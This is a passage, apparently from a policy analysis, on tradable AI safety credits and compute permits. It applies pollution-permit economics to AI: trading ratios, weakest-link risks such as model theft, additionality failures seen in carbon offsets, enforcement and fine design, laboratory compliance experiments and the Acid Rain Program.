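An authority could repair this with a trading ratio of 4:1, which would require A to buy four units from B for every unit it skips. The trade would still save $2 million and leave risk unchanged. But the authority has to know the weights. If a unit at A really removes 8 units of risk, the same trade raises total risk by 4. Overestimating A's weight would lower total risk instead, but the errors probably wouldn't cancel out, because developers know more about their own work than the authority does. Those whose work is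 worth less than the ratio implies have the most to gain from selling. The weights would also keep changing, for example if A released a more capable model or fixed the weakness that made its safety work so valuable.

Trade can raise risk even between identical developers. Suppose two companies must each spend 25% of their compute on safety, but one buys credits from the other, so the buyer spends only 5% and the seller spends 45%. If each learns only from its own research, Gan's assumptions imply that the buyer learns 38% more slowly than it would without trading, while the seller learns only 24% faster. After a year, their combined risk from models of a given capability, developed at a given pace, would be about 28% higher than without trading. If both could use everything that either learned, the split would matter much less.

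Air pollution raises a similar problem. Suppose two power stations are each allowed to emit 50 tonnes of soot, and one buys permits for 30 tonnes from the other. Total emissions are still 100 tonnes, but people near the buyer now live beside a plant that emits 80 tonnes instead of 50. A place where trading concentrates pollution is called a hot spot. Montgomery's permits, which cover pollution where it lands, would prevent this because they limit each neighbourhood separately.

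The example shows that a cap on total emissions allows hot spots, but not how common they are. That depends on whether the plants that buy permits, because cutting emissions is most expensive for them, are near many people. A developer's customers would be the AI equivalent of a neighbourhood. If a company sold an unreliable medical chatbot and bought credits instead of fixing it, patients would bear the risk, however much safety research the seller of the credits did elsewhere.

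### Goods that depend on the weakest contributor

Safety is partly a public good, meaning everyone can benefit from it and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Jack Hirshleifer (1983) examined two alternatives in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. The smallest contribution determines the level of a weakest-link good, and the largest determines the level of a best-shot good.

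Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the distinction to computer security, using the example of a city under attack. If the strength of the city's wall depends on the builders' combined effort, every builder's work helps. If the attackers can climb over the lowest section, the city's survival depends on the least diligent builder. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the most diligent builder.

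The three cases give very different verdicts on the same trade. Suppose three developers must each do 10 units of safety work, and A pays C to do 8 of its units:

| | A | B | C | Sum | Smallest | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without trade | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| With trade | 2 | 10 | 18 | 30 | 2 | 18 |

The trade does no harm if safety depends on the sum of developers' contributions. It removes 80% of the protection if safety depends on the smallest contribution (a weakest-link good), and it nearly doubles the benefit if safety depends on the largest (a best-shot good).

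Model theft is the clearest weakest-link risk in AI. If three companies have equally dangerous models, a thief only has to break into the one with the worst security, and better security at the other two doesn't help.

Accident risks roughly add up across companies, even though one accident could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Theft is different, because the worst company determines the risk if thieves look for the easiest target. If three companies each have an independent 1% chance of a disaster, the chance of at least one is 2.97%. If trading changed their chances to 2.5%, 0.25% and 0.25%, it would be 2.99%. Accident risks also roughly add up in Gan's model, where a catastrophe at any company destroys every company's stake. Companies could therefore trade accident risk without much harm if assessors could measure it. Trading the effort that goes into reducing that risk is less safe,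 because the same effort may achieve more at one company than at another.

Shared research often resembles a best-shot good. If one company finds a reliable way to detect deception in AI models and publishes it, the others don't need to rediscover it. It makes sense to leave such work to whoever does it best, and trading would help make that happen.

Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions come much closer to the ideal amount for a weakest-link good than for an ordinary public good, and fall further short for a best-shot good. The intuition is that nobody can rely on someone else to make up for a missing link. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions in experiments where people contributed in turn, and reported that the results strongly confirmed them. These findings might seem to suggest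 that weakest-link risks need less regulation.

AI companies, however, differ in what they stand to lose and what safety costs them. In Varian's model, the participant with the least to gain from security relative to its cost sets the level for everyone. Adding participants makes a low level more likely, because there is a greater chance that one of them finds security very expensive. When participants act at the same time, many outcomes are possible, including one in which nobody makes any effort, because spending on security is wasted if someone else is careless.

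Varian recommends a negligence rule for weakest-link goods, because making participants pay for any failure doesn't generally produce the right amount of effort. Under this rule, a court defines a standard of due care, and anyone who falls short pays for the others' losses. A developer could not meet such a standard by paying a competitor to be extra careful. For weakest-link risks, the economics therefore supports a minimum standard that developers cannot trade.

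### A fixed floor with trading above it

An authority could separate the work that protects a developer's own models from the research that helps everyone, and allow trading only in the research. Suppose three developers have 100, 60 and 40 units of compute. A 25% safety minimum requires them to spend 25, 15 and 10 units. The authority might reserve 5% of each developer's compute for its own safeguards, such as monitoring its models and protecting them from theft:

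| | A | B | C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own safeguards, not tradable | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Shared research required | 20 | 12 | 8 | 40 |
| Shared research after A buys 12 credits from C | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40 |

The AI Futures Project's rule already partly does this, because a company that donates compute to nonprofits is supporting research done by someone else. Tradable credits would also let it pay another company to do the research, at a market price.

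Compute is a crude measure for the floor, though. A company could spend 5% of its compute on monitoring and still leave its models easy to steal. A floor that specified the required protections, like Varian's standard of due care, would address the danger more directly, but somebody would have to write it and keep it up to date.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and specialist companies that adapt it for particular uses. In the model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialists can make the finished products less safe than they would be with no regulation, because the general developer invests less in safety when it knows the specialists will have to meet the standard anyway. In the paper's example with three uses, regulating only the general developer slightly improves safety in each. Credits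 could backfire in a similar way if developers cut their own research when they expected a credit seller to publish something they could use.

A developer's own safeguards are also hard to separate from shared research. A new method for monitoring models may be useful to everyone, but a developer may be able to test it properly only on its own unreleased models. Publishing security research in full can help attackers. The most relevant safety work may therefore be the hardest to share, and if only published research could be traded, developers would shift their effort towards work that is easy to publish.

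Blomquist and colleagues argue that treating safety as a collective responsibility must not make the leading developers less accountable. These developers have the most influence over whether AI is safe, and they could afford to buy the most credits. A high floor on the safety work each developer must do itself would limit how much they could replace with credits, but it would also leave less to trade and so reduce the savings.

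Governments could also pay for shared research directly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a joint Safety Project that would give researchers exceptional compute, engineers and access to models, partly because the market may underfund safety research, which is a public good. If companies paid for the project through a levy, an authority would not need to decide how much one company's research is worth relative to another's. Without a credit market, it would be harder to find the cheapest researchers, but the project could invite researchers to compete for grants.

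### Whether the seller would have done the work anyway

Additionality is the condition that credited work would not have happened without the credit. Suppose the authority requires 25 units of safety work from each of two developers. Without the requirement, A would do 30 units and B would do 10. With the requirement but no trading, A does 30 and B does 25, for a total of 55. If A sells its 5 surplus units to B as credits, B does only 20 and the total falls to 50. Both developers still comply, but B has bought credits for work that A would have done anyway.

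Developers have reasons to do some safety work voluntarily. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider whose business customers bear costs when its model is unsafe. Customers will pay more for a safer model, so the provider invests in safety to charge higher fees. Competition among the customers generally increases this investment. An authority should therefore not assume that developers would do no safety work without a credit, but it cannot directly observe what they would have done.

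Carbon offsets show how badly a credit scheme can fail. An offset is a credit for reducing emissions where no cap applies, which a buyer can use to justify its own emissions. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects and compared the reductions the studies estimated with the credits the projects had received. Of 972 million credits, 812 million probably did not represent real reductions.

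| Project type | Real reductions as a share of credits |
| --- | --- |
| Wind power in China | 0% |
| Forest management in the United States | 0% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Destruction of SF6, an industrial greenhouse gas | 16% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destruction of HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68% |

The two zeros mean that the studies found no statistically significant reduction. The review covers about a fifth of all credits issued, and the underlying studies don't all check for the same problems. Those on cookstoves mostly examine whether projects exaggerated fuel savings, not whether families would have bought the stoves anyway. Estimates also differ between researchers. For the same 26 anti-deforestation projects, one group put the share of real reductions at 10.5% and another at 18.5%. Both figures are low, but the gap shows that baselines are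 uncertain even years later.

The American forest projects failed mainly because of who joined. The rules often set the baseline at the average amount of carbon in similar forests nearby. Owners who had cut fewer trees than average for decades could sign up, collect credits for being above average and go on managing their forests as before. Safety credits with an industry-average baseline would likewise attract developers that already did more safety work than their competitors.

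*Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) found similar waste among Indian wind farms in the Clean Development Mechanism, the world's largest offset programme. Of the 1,346 farms in the data, 476 had registered for credits. The researchers looked for registered farms that were larger, windier and closer to the electricity grid than a farm built without credits in the same state and year. One registered farm in Gujarat had a capacity of 91.8 megawatts. Ten miles away, a developer had built a 7.5-megawatt farm without credits, in a less windy place and farther from a substation. If the small farm was worth building without credits, the large one almost certainly was too.

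By this test, 257 of the 476 farms would very likely have gone ahead anyway, and they accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power. This is a lower bound, because the test catches only the most obvious cases. If polluters used all those credits to emit more, the result was 28 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide. The other registered farms could have made up for this only if each of their credits represented 2.12 tonnes of real reductions instead of one. A lottery would have given fewer credits to the obvious cases.

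India's environment ministry, an accredited evaluator and an international board each had to approve a project under the programme. The main test was whether a wind farm needed the income from credits to be profitable enough to build, but the developers supplied the figures, and officials often could not verify them. Calel and colleagues also blame the Indian authorities' preference for large projects in good locations, which were the most likely to be profitable without credits.

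Checking AI safety credits would probably be harder. Calel and colleagues could compare hundreds of wind farms with and without credits, whereas only a few companies train the most advanced models, and all of them might be in the scheme. An auditor would have to rely on a company's account of its plans, which can change for reasons unrelated to credits. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of its compute to a new safety team, and the team no longer existed a year later. An auditor who used the promise as the baseline would have given OpenAI too few credits for any later safety work, while one who ignored it might have given it credits for work it had already promised.

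One way to avoid guessing is to use last year's spending as the baseline. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a 25% tax credit for AI security research, available only to companies that spend more than they did the year before and publish their findings. But last year's level is a poor guide in a fast-growing industry. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, and safety stays at 5% of the total, its safety compute quadruples in a year and three-quarters of it would count as new. A company could also earn credit by alternating between low and high spending. One that did 50 units of work one year and 150 the next could earn credit for 100 additional units every other year, while one that did 100 units every year would earn nothing.

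A baseline can also reward companies for making things worse first. Calel and colleagues cite evidence that refrigerant factories in China and Russia ran overtime to produce more HFC-23, because the credits for destroying the gas were worth much more than the refrigerant. If AI companies earned credits for reducing their estimated risk, a company that cut its monthly risk from 3% to 2% would have a one-point reduction to sell, but one that had always stayed at 0.5% would have nothing to sell. A fixed ceiling for every company avoids this problem.

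Better measurement and stricter eligibility would help. In the cookstove projects, the method that metered stove or fuel use directly was the least likely to overstate savings, which is a reason to meter safety compute. Malte Toetzke, who co-wrote the offset review, suggests in a Technical University of Munich press release (TUM, 2024) that credits should go only to projects that are hard to finance any other way. For AI, that might mean favouring research with no obvious commercial use over work that makes a product more reliable. An authority could also require six credits for every unit of safety work that a buyer skips, to match the one-in-six result for carbon. But a uniform discount would drive out good credits, because a seller whose work was entirely real would receive the same price as one whose work was worthless.

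If a developer claims a tax credit for safety work it would have done anyway, taxpayers lose money but the amount of safety work stays the same. If it sells a tradable credit for that work, the buyer does less safety work and the total falls. Calel and colleagues draw this distinction for carbon, where subsidising a project that would have gone ahead anyway is only an inefficient transfer, but issuing offsets for it raises global emissions. An authority that cannot tell which safety work is additional would therefore do less harm by subsidising safety work than by letting developers trade credits for it.

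## Whether trading makes firms comply: theory and laboratory experiments

In the three-developer example so far, every developer complies. But a developer could use more compute than its permits cover and hope that nobody checks. Economists developed much of the theory of this kind of cheating in the 1990s, for pollution permits, and some of them later tested it on students in laboratory markets. Trading helps compliance in some circumstances and undermines it in others, depending in large part on how the fines work and whether the authority can punish every seller.

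### The compliance condition

Suppose a developer uses e units of compute but holds only l permits, so it is e − l units short. The authority audits it with probability π, an audit always reveals the shortage, and the fine is F for each missing unit. Adding the expected fine to the earlier formula for a firm's bill gives

c(u − e) + p × (l − a) + π × F × (e − l).

As before, u is its use with no scheme and a is the number of permits it received for free. One more permit costs p and saves π × F in expected fines, so a developer that minimises its expected bill will buy it as long as

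p ≤ π × F.

If a permit costs $1 million and the authority audits one developer in ten, the fine must be at least $10 million per missing permit. If it audits half of them, $2 million is enough.

A fine fixed in dollars can become too small when the permit price rises. This could easily happen with compute if the authority kept lowering its cap to offset better algorithms. Stranlund and Chavez (2000), in *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with a Self-Reporting Requirement*, consider tying the fine to the permit price. If the fine is m times the price, the condition becomes π × m ≥ 1. With a 10% chance of an audit, a fine of ten times the price is then enough, however expensive permits become.

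A developer with a fixed limit cannot buy permits, so it compares the expected fine, π × F, with its own marginal cost of cutting. It complies only if the last cut needed to meet its limit costs no more than the expected fine.

### Fixed and tradable limits compared

In the example, limits of 70, 42 and 28 units require A, B and C to cut 30, 18 and 12 units. Suppose the expected fine is 20 for each excess unit. With fixed limits, A cuts only 20 units, because any further cut would cost more than the fine. It uses 80 units, 10 over its limit. B and C comply because their most expensive cuts cost 18 and 12, less than the fine, so total use is 150 units.

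With trade, the permit price is 20 and total use is 140. At that price, covering A's last 10 units costs the same as the expected fine, so A is indifferent between buying the permits and risking the fine. But if A didn't buy them, their price would fall below 20, and A would then do better to buy them.

An expected fine of 10 is too low for trade to help. With fixed limits, each developer cuts 10 units, which leaves A 20 units over its limit, B 8 over and C 2 over. With trade, nobody will pay more than 10 for a permit, so the price falls to 10 and each developer again cuts 10 units. Either way, total use is 170, which is 30 units over the combined limit.

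| Expected fine per missing unit | Units missing with fixed limits | Units missing with trade | Permit price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 15 | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Trade cannot increase the total shortage if every developer faces the same expected fine for each missing unit. Under fixed limits, a developer stops cutting when it reaches its limit, even if further cuts would cost less than the fine. Trade leads it to make those cuts and sell the spare permits to a developer that would otherwise go short.

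The result can reverse if the fine does not grow with the violation. Suppose any violation, however large, carries an expected fine of 500. With fixed limits, everyone complies, because ignoring the limit would save A only 450, B 162 and C 72. With trade at a price of 20, A could sell all 70 of its permits for 1,400, go back to using 100 units and avoid the 400 that compliance costs it, gaining 1,800 before the fine. B would gain 1,000 and C 600. The sales would push the price down, and some developers might then prefer to comply, but the fine would no longer secure full compliance.

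Keeler (1990), in *Marketable Pollution Permits with Incomplete Enforcement*, set out to compare permits with uniform standards when enforcement is incomplete. His later article considered expected fines that rise in proportion to the size of the violation, faster than that, and more slowly. Stranlund and Dhanda (1999), in *Endogenous Monitoring and Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System*, report Keeler's conclusion that violations, and therefore total emissions, can be greater with permits. They also cite Arun Malik's 1992 finding that a permit system may cost more to enforce to a given standard. In the three-developer example, trade saves 84, so the benefit would disappear if the extra enforcement cost more than that.

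### Whom to audit

When permits can be traded, a developer's own costs do not affect whether it complies at a given permit price. Stranlund and Dhanda show that these costs do not affect the size of a violation either. In their model, many small firms trade in a competitive market, and each additional missing permit brings a larger fine than the last. A firm leaves permits unbought until the expected fine for the next missing permit equals the permit price. Since all firms face the same price, those that also face the same audits and fines fall short by the same number of permits.

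Suppose the expected fine on an additional missing unit starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every unit a developer is already short. With fixed limits, A is 10 units short, B 4 and C 1. With trade, the price settles at 15 and each developer is 5 short. The total is 15 in both cases, but with trade a developer's shortfall no longer depends on how expensive it finds cutting.

A firm can reduce its permit shortage by buying permits or by using less compute, and either way it avoids the same fine. It cuts its use until the cost of cutting one more unit equals the permit price, at which point the two options cost the same. If C found a cheaper way to do without compute, it would cut more and sell the permits this freed, but its shortage would not change as long as the permit price stayed the same.

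An authority with a limited budget can use this result to decide which firms to audit. With fixed limits, it should concentrate on firms with high marginal costs, as an earlier model by Devon Garvie and Andrew Keeler showed. With trade, if fines and the cost of an audit are the same for every firm, Stranlund and Dhanda find that auditing all firms equally minimises total violations, so the authority doesn't need to know what it costs each firm to comply.

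Auditing one developer more heavily also affects the others. If the authority watched A closely enough to make it comply fully, A would buy more permits and the price would rise from 15 to 16. B and C would respond by going 6 units short instead of 5:

| Units missing | A | B | C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed limits | 10 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Trade, equal audits | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Trade, A watched closely | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

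A closes most of its five-unit shortfall by holding more permits, which rise from 80 to 84, while its use falls only from 85 units to 84. In Stranlund and Dhanda's model, stricter enforcement changes how much a firm emits only by raising the permit price. A crackdown on one small firm in a large market would therefore reduce that firm's violation without reducing pollution.

Equal audits make less sense if some developers' violations are more dangerous than others'. Penalties might also differ if courts were more lenient in some countries than in others. Stranlund and Dhanda note that an authority would then need to vary its audits and forecast the permit price, which would require some knowledge of firms' costs after all.

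### How violations affect the rest of the market

A permit market can still divide the cuts at the lowest cost when firms cheat. Malik (1990), in *Markets for Pollution Control when Firms Are Noncompliant*, showed that this happens if the chance of an audit is constant or depends only on the size of the violation. In the example with an expected fine of 10, all three developers break the rules, but they all cut 10 units and have the same marginal cost.

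If the chance of an audit depends on something else, a violator's marginal cost differs from the permit price. For a firm that minimises its expected bill, the rule becomes

marginal cost = p + φ × (fine if audited),

where φ is the change in the probability of an audit when the firm uses one more unit and holds one more permit to cover it. Suppose a developer is 10 units short and would pay 200 for each, or 2,000 in all. If every extra unit of compute raised its chance of an audit by a tenth of a percentage point, it would keep cutting until its marginal cost was 2 above the price. A compliant developer would stop at the price, so the same total cut would cost more than necessary. An AI authority would probably accept this inefficiency, because it would have good reasons to inspect the largest users of compute most often.

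Malik also showed that violations usually lower the permit price, because violators buy fewer permits than they need. A low price could therefore mean either that developers have found cheap ways to use less compute or that they are cheating. Honest developers respond to the lower price by reducing their compute use by less, which is legal because they buy permits for what they use.

One violator can have a large effect in a small market. Malik gives the example of a firm that pays a fine and then decides audits are more likely than it had thought. It buys more permits, the price changes, and every other firm may have to trade and adjust its emissions. Some economists had proposed regular auctions for markets with few traders. Malik points out that a firm caught violating between auctions might have to wait for the next one to buy permits, and until then the scheme would work like a set of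 fixed limits.

His analysis assumes that no firm can influence the price, which he admits is doubtful when there are few firms. Chavez and Stranlund (2003) describe earlier work showing that a firm with market power is likely to affect the compliance of every other firm. The initial allocation of permits then largely determines how far the powerful firm can manipulate the market. In *Further Results on Permit Markets with Market Power and Cheating*, Malik (2001) adds that a powerful firm may hold more permits than it needs, and that some cheating by others can then be socially desirable because it offsets the distortion. This might not reassure an authority that capped compute for safety reasons, since the cheating would still add compute.

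### Sellers that nobody can punish

Trade does the most harm when a participant can sell permits without facing a penalty for holding too few. Suppose A and B face an expected fine of at least 30 for each unit they use beyond their allowance and always comply, but nobody can punish C. With fixed limits, C ignores its limit and uses 40 units, while A uses 70 and B uses 42, for a total of 152.

With trade, C sells all 28 of its permits and still uses 40 units. A and B hold all 140 permits and use 140 units between them, so total use is 180 against a cap of 140. The permit price falls to 10 and C earns 280. A and B comply, but the scheme reduces compute by 20 units instead of 60.

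| | Use by A | Use by B | Use by C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone complies, with trade | 80 | 40 | 20 | 140 |
| C unpunished, fixed limits | 70 | 42 | 40 | 152 |
| C unpunished, with trade | 90 | 50 | 40 | 180 |

It would be better to leave C out of the scheme. If A and B shared 112 permits and C received none, C would still use 40 units and the total would be 152. A member that accepts permits but not penalties can therefore do more damage than a non-signatory that accepts neither. This matters especially in an international scheme, because other countries may be unable to fine a state or a developer that it protects.

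The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty, set emissions limits for industrialised countries and let them trade allowances. To prevent overselling, a rule called the commitment period reserve required each country to keep a minimum number of allowances in its account. The minimum was 90% of its original allocation or five times its most recently reviewed annual emissions, whichever was lower. The multiple was five because the first commitment period lasted five years.

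In a one-year version of this rule, C would have to keep either 90% of its 28 permits (25.2) or enough to cover its most recently reviewed use (40), whichever is lower. It could therefore sell only 2.8 permits. If it still used 40 units, total use would be 154.8 instead of 180. The reserve would prevent most of the extra damage from trade, although C could still exceed its own limit.

The rule also restricts honest sellers. In the original example, C cuts its use to 20 units and sells 8 permits. Under the reserve, it could sell only 2.8 until a review confirmed that its use had fallen to 20, at which point the minimum would also fall to 20. If C instead used the 25.2 units covered by the permits it had to keep, the cuts would cost about 620 in total, compared with 600 under unrestricted trade and 684 without trade, so about three-quarters of the saving would remain. However, the reserve depends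 on an accurate review. If C used 40 units but persuaded the reviewers that it had used 20, it could sell 8 permits and total use would be 160.

Another approach is to make buyers liable, so that if C oversells, the authority cancels the permits C sold. Buyers would then have a reason to check the seller. If permits from a reliable seller cost 20 and A thought there was an even chance that C's would become worthless, A would pay C at most 10. Buyer liability protects the cap, but permits from different sellers would no longer be interchangeable, which would make trading harder. AI developers would also have to judge how much compute their competitors were secretly using.

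An authority could avoid the problem by letting developers sell only the permits they had left over at the end of the year, after an audit. C would have none to sell, because it had used 40 units. But developers need to know before a large training run whether they will have enough permits, and under this rule they could not buy any until afterwards.

### Compliance in laboratory markets

These theories are hard to test in real permit markets because some of the best-known ones have had few violations. James Murphy and John Stranlund therefore set up small markets at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, in which students could make money by cheating.

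For *Direct and market effects of enforcing emissions trading programs*, Murphy and Stranlund (2006) recruited 138 students for 27 sessions, each with eight participants. In every round, each student decided how many units of an imaginary good to produce. Four of the eight earned more from additional production and could make up to 17 units, while the other four could make up to 8. The rules required a permit for every unit, but students could produce without one. The instructions did not mention pollution, in case students' views about the environment affected the results.

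Each round lasted five minutes, and students could buy and sell permits in a computerised auction throughout. They had to choose how much to produce in the first four minutes and could use the last minute to adjust their permits. The computer then audited each student with a known probability of 35% or 70%, and the fine rose with each missing permit. Each group could produce 100 units but had only 28 or 56 permits. After 12 rounds, students had earned an average of about $14, plus $7 for turning up.

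Murphy and Stranlund found that stronger enforcement had the two effects the theory predicts. Moving from weak to medium enforcement directly reduced the average violation by 1.66 units. It also raised the permit price by 2.56 experimental dollars, which led students to cheat more and increased the average violation by 0.31 units. The price effect therefore offset about 18% of the direct effect, much less than the predicted 58%. As in the theory, enforcement reduced production only by raising the permit price.

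*A laboratory investigation of compliance behavior under tradable emissions rights* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2007) added sessions with fines high enough to make full compliance the best choice, bringing the total to 176 students in 36 market sessions. Average prices and violations are identical in the nine treatments the two articles share, so the second article mostly extends the first and is not an independent replication.

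They also ran sessions with 132 students who could not trade their permits, which allows a comparison between fixed and tradable limits. The working-paper version, Murphy and Stranlund (2005), gives the average violation for each kind of student. Multiplying these averages by the number of students gives the total shortage in a typical round:

| Permits | Enforcement | Units missing with fixed limits | Units missing with trade |
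| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 | Strong | 3 | 2 |
| 28 | Medium, frequent audits | 21 | 20 |
| 28 | Medium, rare audits | 18 | 12 |
| 28 | Weak | 28 | 28 |
| 56 | Strong | 2 | 1 |
| 56 | Medium, frequent audits | 11 | 8 |
| 56 | Medium, rare audits | 10 | 9 |
| 56 | Weak | 16 | 20 |

Across the eight treatments, the total shortage was about 9% lower with trade. The working paper does not test whether this small difference could be due to chance. Strengthening enforcement reduced the shortage far more than introducing trade did. With 28 permits, moving from weak to strong enforcement eliminated more than 90% of the shortage whether or not students could trade. The exception in the last row suggests that trade may not help when enforcement is weak.

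The evidence on who cheats is clearer. With fixed limits, students who earned more from production exceeded their limits by about 2 units more on average than the others did. When students could trade permits, this difference disappeared, as Stranlund and Dhanda had predicted. How much each student cheated seemed to depend on the permit price rather than on the student's own profits.

Students whose initial allocation made them likely buyers fell short of the permits they needed by about 0.7 units more than likely sellers did, although in theory the initial allocation should not have mattered. Among experienced students, the difference arose because some sellers complied fully when a small violation would have earned them more. Sellers also kept more permits than predicted, and prices were generally too high. Murphy and Stranlund considered three explanations, that people value what they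 already own more highly, that sellers had market power and that students disliked risk, but found none satisfactory.

An inspector who wanted to catch violators would therefore have some reason to check buyers first, which in the three-developer example means A, the largest. But Murphy and Stranlund found no significant difference in how much buyers and sellers reduced their violations when enforcement became stricter, so the experiment doesn't justify auditing buyers more often if the goal is to minimise total violations.

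The experiment also compared frequent audits and small fines with rare audits and large fines. A 70% chance of paying 6 and a 35% chance of paying 12 both give an expected fine of 4.2, and their effects on violations were statistically indistinguishable. This suggests that an authority might save money by auditing less and fining more, but the two combinations did not always produce similar permit prices. With 28 permits, the average price was 13.26 when audits were rare and 9.61 when they were frequent, while the theory predicted about 8 in both cases.

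### Uncertain use and false reports

In Murphy and Stranlund's experiments, students controlled their production exactly, and unused permits expired after each round. Real firms often cannot predict how much they will emit, and many schemes let them bank unused permits for later use. An AI developer's compute use could also be hard to predict, for example if a training run fails and has to start again or customer demand rises unexpectedly.

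Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *Emissions variability in tradable permit markets with imperfect enforcement and banking*, studied compliance in a laboratory permit market. Participants planned their production and emission controls, and then a random shock changed their emissions. They could trade again to cover a shortage or sell a surplus before reporting their emissions to the authority. In some sessions they could bank permits. Participants with worse compliance records went into a different inspection group.

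In an early version of the study, *Correlated Emissions Variability in Tradable Permit Markets with Imperfect Enforcement*, Gangadharan and Cason (2004) reported preliminary results in which prices were two to three times as volatile without banking. Banking lets firms use permits saved in good years to cover bad ones, so a shock has less effect on the price. However, Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon (2011) summarise the final study as finding that banking also led to significant noncompliance.

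This is probably because banking gives a firm a reason to underreport even in a year when it has enough permits. Suppose C holds 28 permits and uses 25 units. If unused permits expire and nobody wants to buy them, C gains nothing by reporting only 15. If C can bank them, the false report leaves it with ten more permits to use or sell next year than an honest one would.

A developer can break the rules by admitting that it has too few permits or by reporting less use than it really had. A dishonest developer would choose the false report, because it appears to comply if it claims to have used exactly as many units as it has permits for. Stranlund and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, with banking and imperfect monitoring, a higher fine for false reporting reduces the monitoring an authority needs, but a higher fine for lacking permits does not. The main task is therefore to make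 firms report truthfully. The compliance condition still applies if F is the fine for each unit that a developer conceals.

### From students to AI developers

Cason (2010), in *What Can Laboratory Experiments Teach Us About Emissions Permit Market Design?*, describes the laboratory as a test bed for features such as auctions, banking and liability rules. Experiments can reveal flaws in a design before anyone depends on it. But no published experiment appears to have tested compute permits, and student subjects may not behave as the largest AI companies would.

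The number of participants is not necessarily a problem, because a market in permits for the largest training runs could plausibly have eight traders. When Murphy and Stranlund made cheating impossible, prices in their eight-person markets quickly reached the level that theory predicts for a competitive market. But no student was large enough to dominate the market as a leading AI company might.

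The choice of participants may matter more. Murphy and Stranlund mention an earlier experiment on antitrust law by Michael Block and Vernon Gerety, in which university students responded more to the size of a penalty than to the frequency of monitoring, while convicted prisoners did the opposite. AI executives may resemble neither group, but the difference is a reason to doubt that rare audits with large fines would work as well on companies as on students.

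The students also risked only a few dollars, and people tend to be roughly risk-neutral when the stakes are that small. A developer that needed 100 permits at $1 million each could save $100 million by buying none. To deter this, the fine would have to be at least $1 billion if the chance of an audit were 10%, and $10 billion if it were 1%. Some developers could not pay that much, and a fine larger than everything a company owns deters it no more than losing everything would. (One of Murphy and Stranlund's students went bankrupt after three rounds with fixed limits, and they excluded the data.) To deter a developer that could not pay the fine, the authority would have to audit more often or use a different penalty, such as cutting off its supply of chips.

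In the experiments, students knew the exact probability of an audit, and audits were always accurate. Malik points out that firms act on their own estimate of this probability, which may be wrong. A developer that thought it could hide a data centre would act as if the expected fine were close to zero. Experiments with perfect audits cannot show how common that belief would be.

These experiments did not test a race between developers. In the earlier example, where the fine starts at 10 and rises by 1 per missing unit, suppose that A hopes to build the most capable model first and would now use 130 units without a limit, instead of 100. With fixed limits, A's shortage rises from 10 to 25, while B and C remain 4 and 1 short. With trade, A's extra demand raises the permit price from 15 to 20, and each developer's shortage rises from 5 to 10. The total shortage is 30 either way, but with trade,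 A's racing leads B and C to cheat more even if they are not racing.

This calculation assumes that the value of compute gradually declines with each additional unit. If the first company to reach some capability gained a lasting advantage, a developer might value the last units it needed to get there far more than the rest. It could buy permits for those units if its competitors were willing to sell. If they refused, it would, like a developer with a fixed limit, compare the fine with what it could gain by getting there first.

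Timing makes this worse. The laboratory audits came at the end of each five-minute round, and every student then started again with new permits and $10. A developer that secretly exceeded its permits would keep the model after paying the fine, and might have earned enough from it to pay easily. The experiments support the prediction that developers will cheat less when the expected fine rises, but they provide little evidence of how large a fine would stop a company that thinks it is about to win.

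## Measurement and enforcement in working permit markets and in AI

Audits in the laboratory markets were always accurate, but real regulators have to find out what each firm did. They divide this job into monitoring (measuring the regulated activity), reporting (sending the figures to an authority) and verification (having somebody other than the firm check them). The authority then fines any firm whose figure exceeds its permits.

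The emissions markets with the best compliance records do all this well and fine violators almost automatically. Trading may therefore contribute little to their compliance, since a fixed limit with the same meters and fines might work as well. The records of four schemes help test this.

### The Acid Rain Program

Since 1995, the American Acid Rain Program has used tradable allowances to limit sulphur dioxide from power stations. Plants must monitor their emissions continuously, record the data hourly and report them quarterly to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to EPA's *Guidance and Fact Sheets*, the monitoring is partly there to "provide credibility to the trading component".

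After each year ends, EPA checks the data and moves allowances for the plant's emissions into a permanent retirement account. Its *Acid Rain Program Annual Reconciliation Fact Sheet* puts the penalty for a shortage at $3,152 per ton in 2006, the $2,000 in the 1990 law adjusted for inflation. The regulation, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *72.9 Standard requirements*, requires owners to pay "without demand", so no official has to decide whether a violation deserves a fine. Under *40 CFR Part 77* (2015), EPA also deducts allowances to offset the excess emissions.

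The deduction makes accurate measurement much more valuable. A plant that goes one allowance short saves the price, p. If the agency catches it, with probability π, it pays the fine, F, and also loses an allowance worth about p. Complying is cheaper as long as p ≤ π × (F + p), which rearranges to

p ≤ π × F / (1 − π).

With the fine alone, the limit was π × F. For a fine of $1,000, the two rules compare as follows:

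| Chance of detection | Highest price at which firms comply, fine only | Highest price at which firms comply, fine and deduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $100 | $111 |
| 50% | $500 | $1,000 |
| 90% | $900 | $9,000 |
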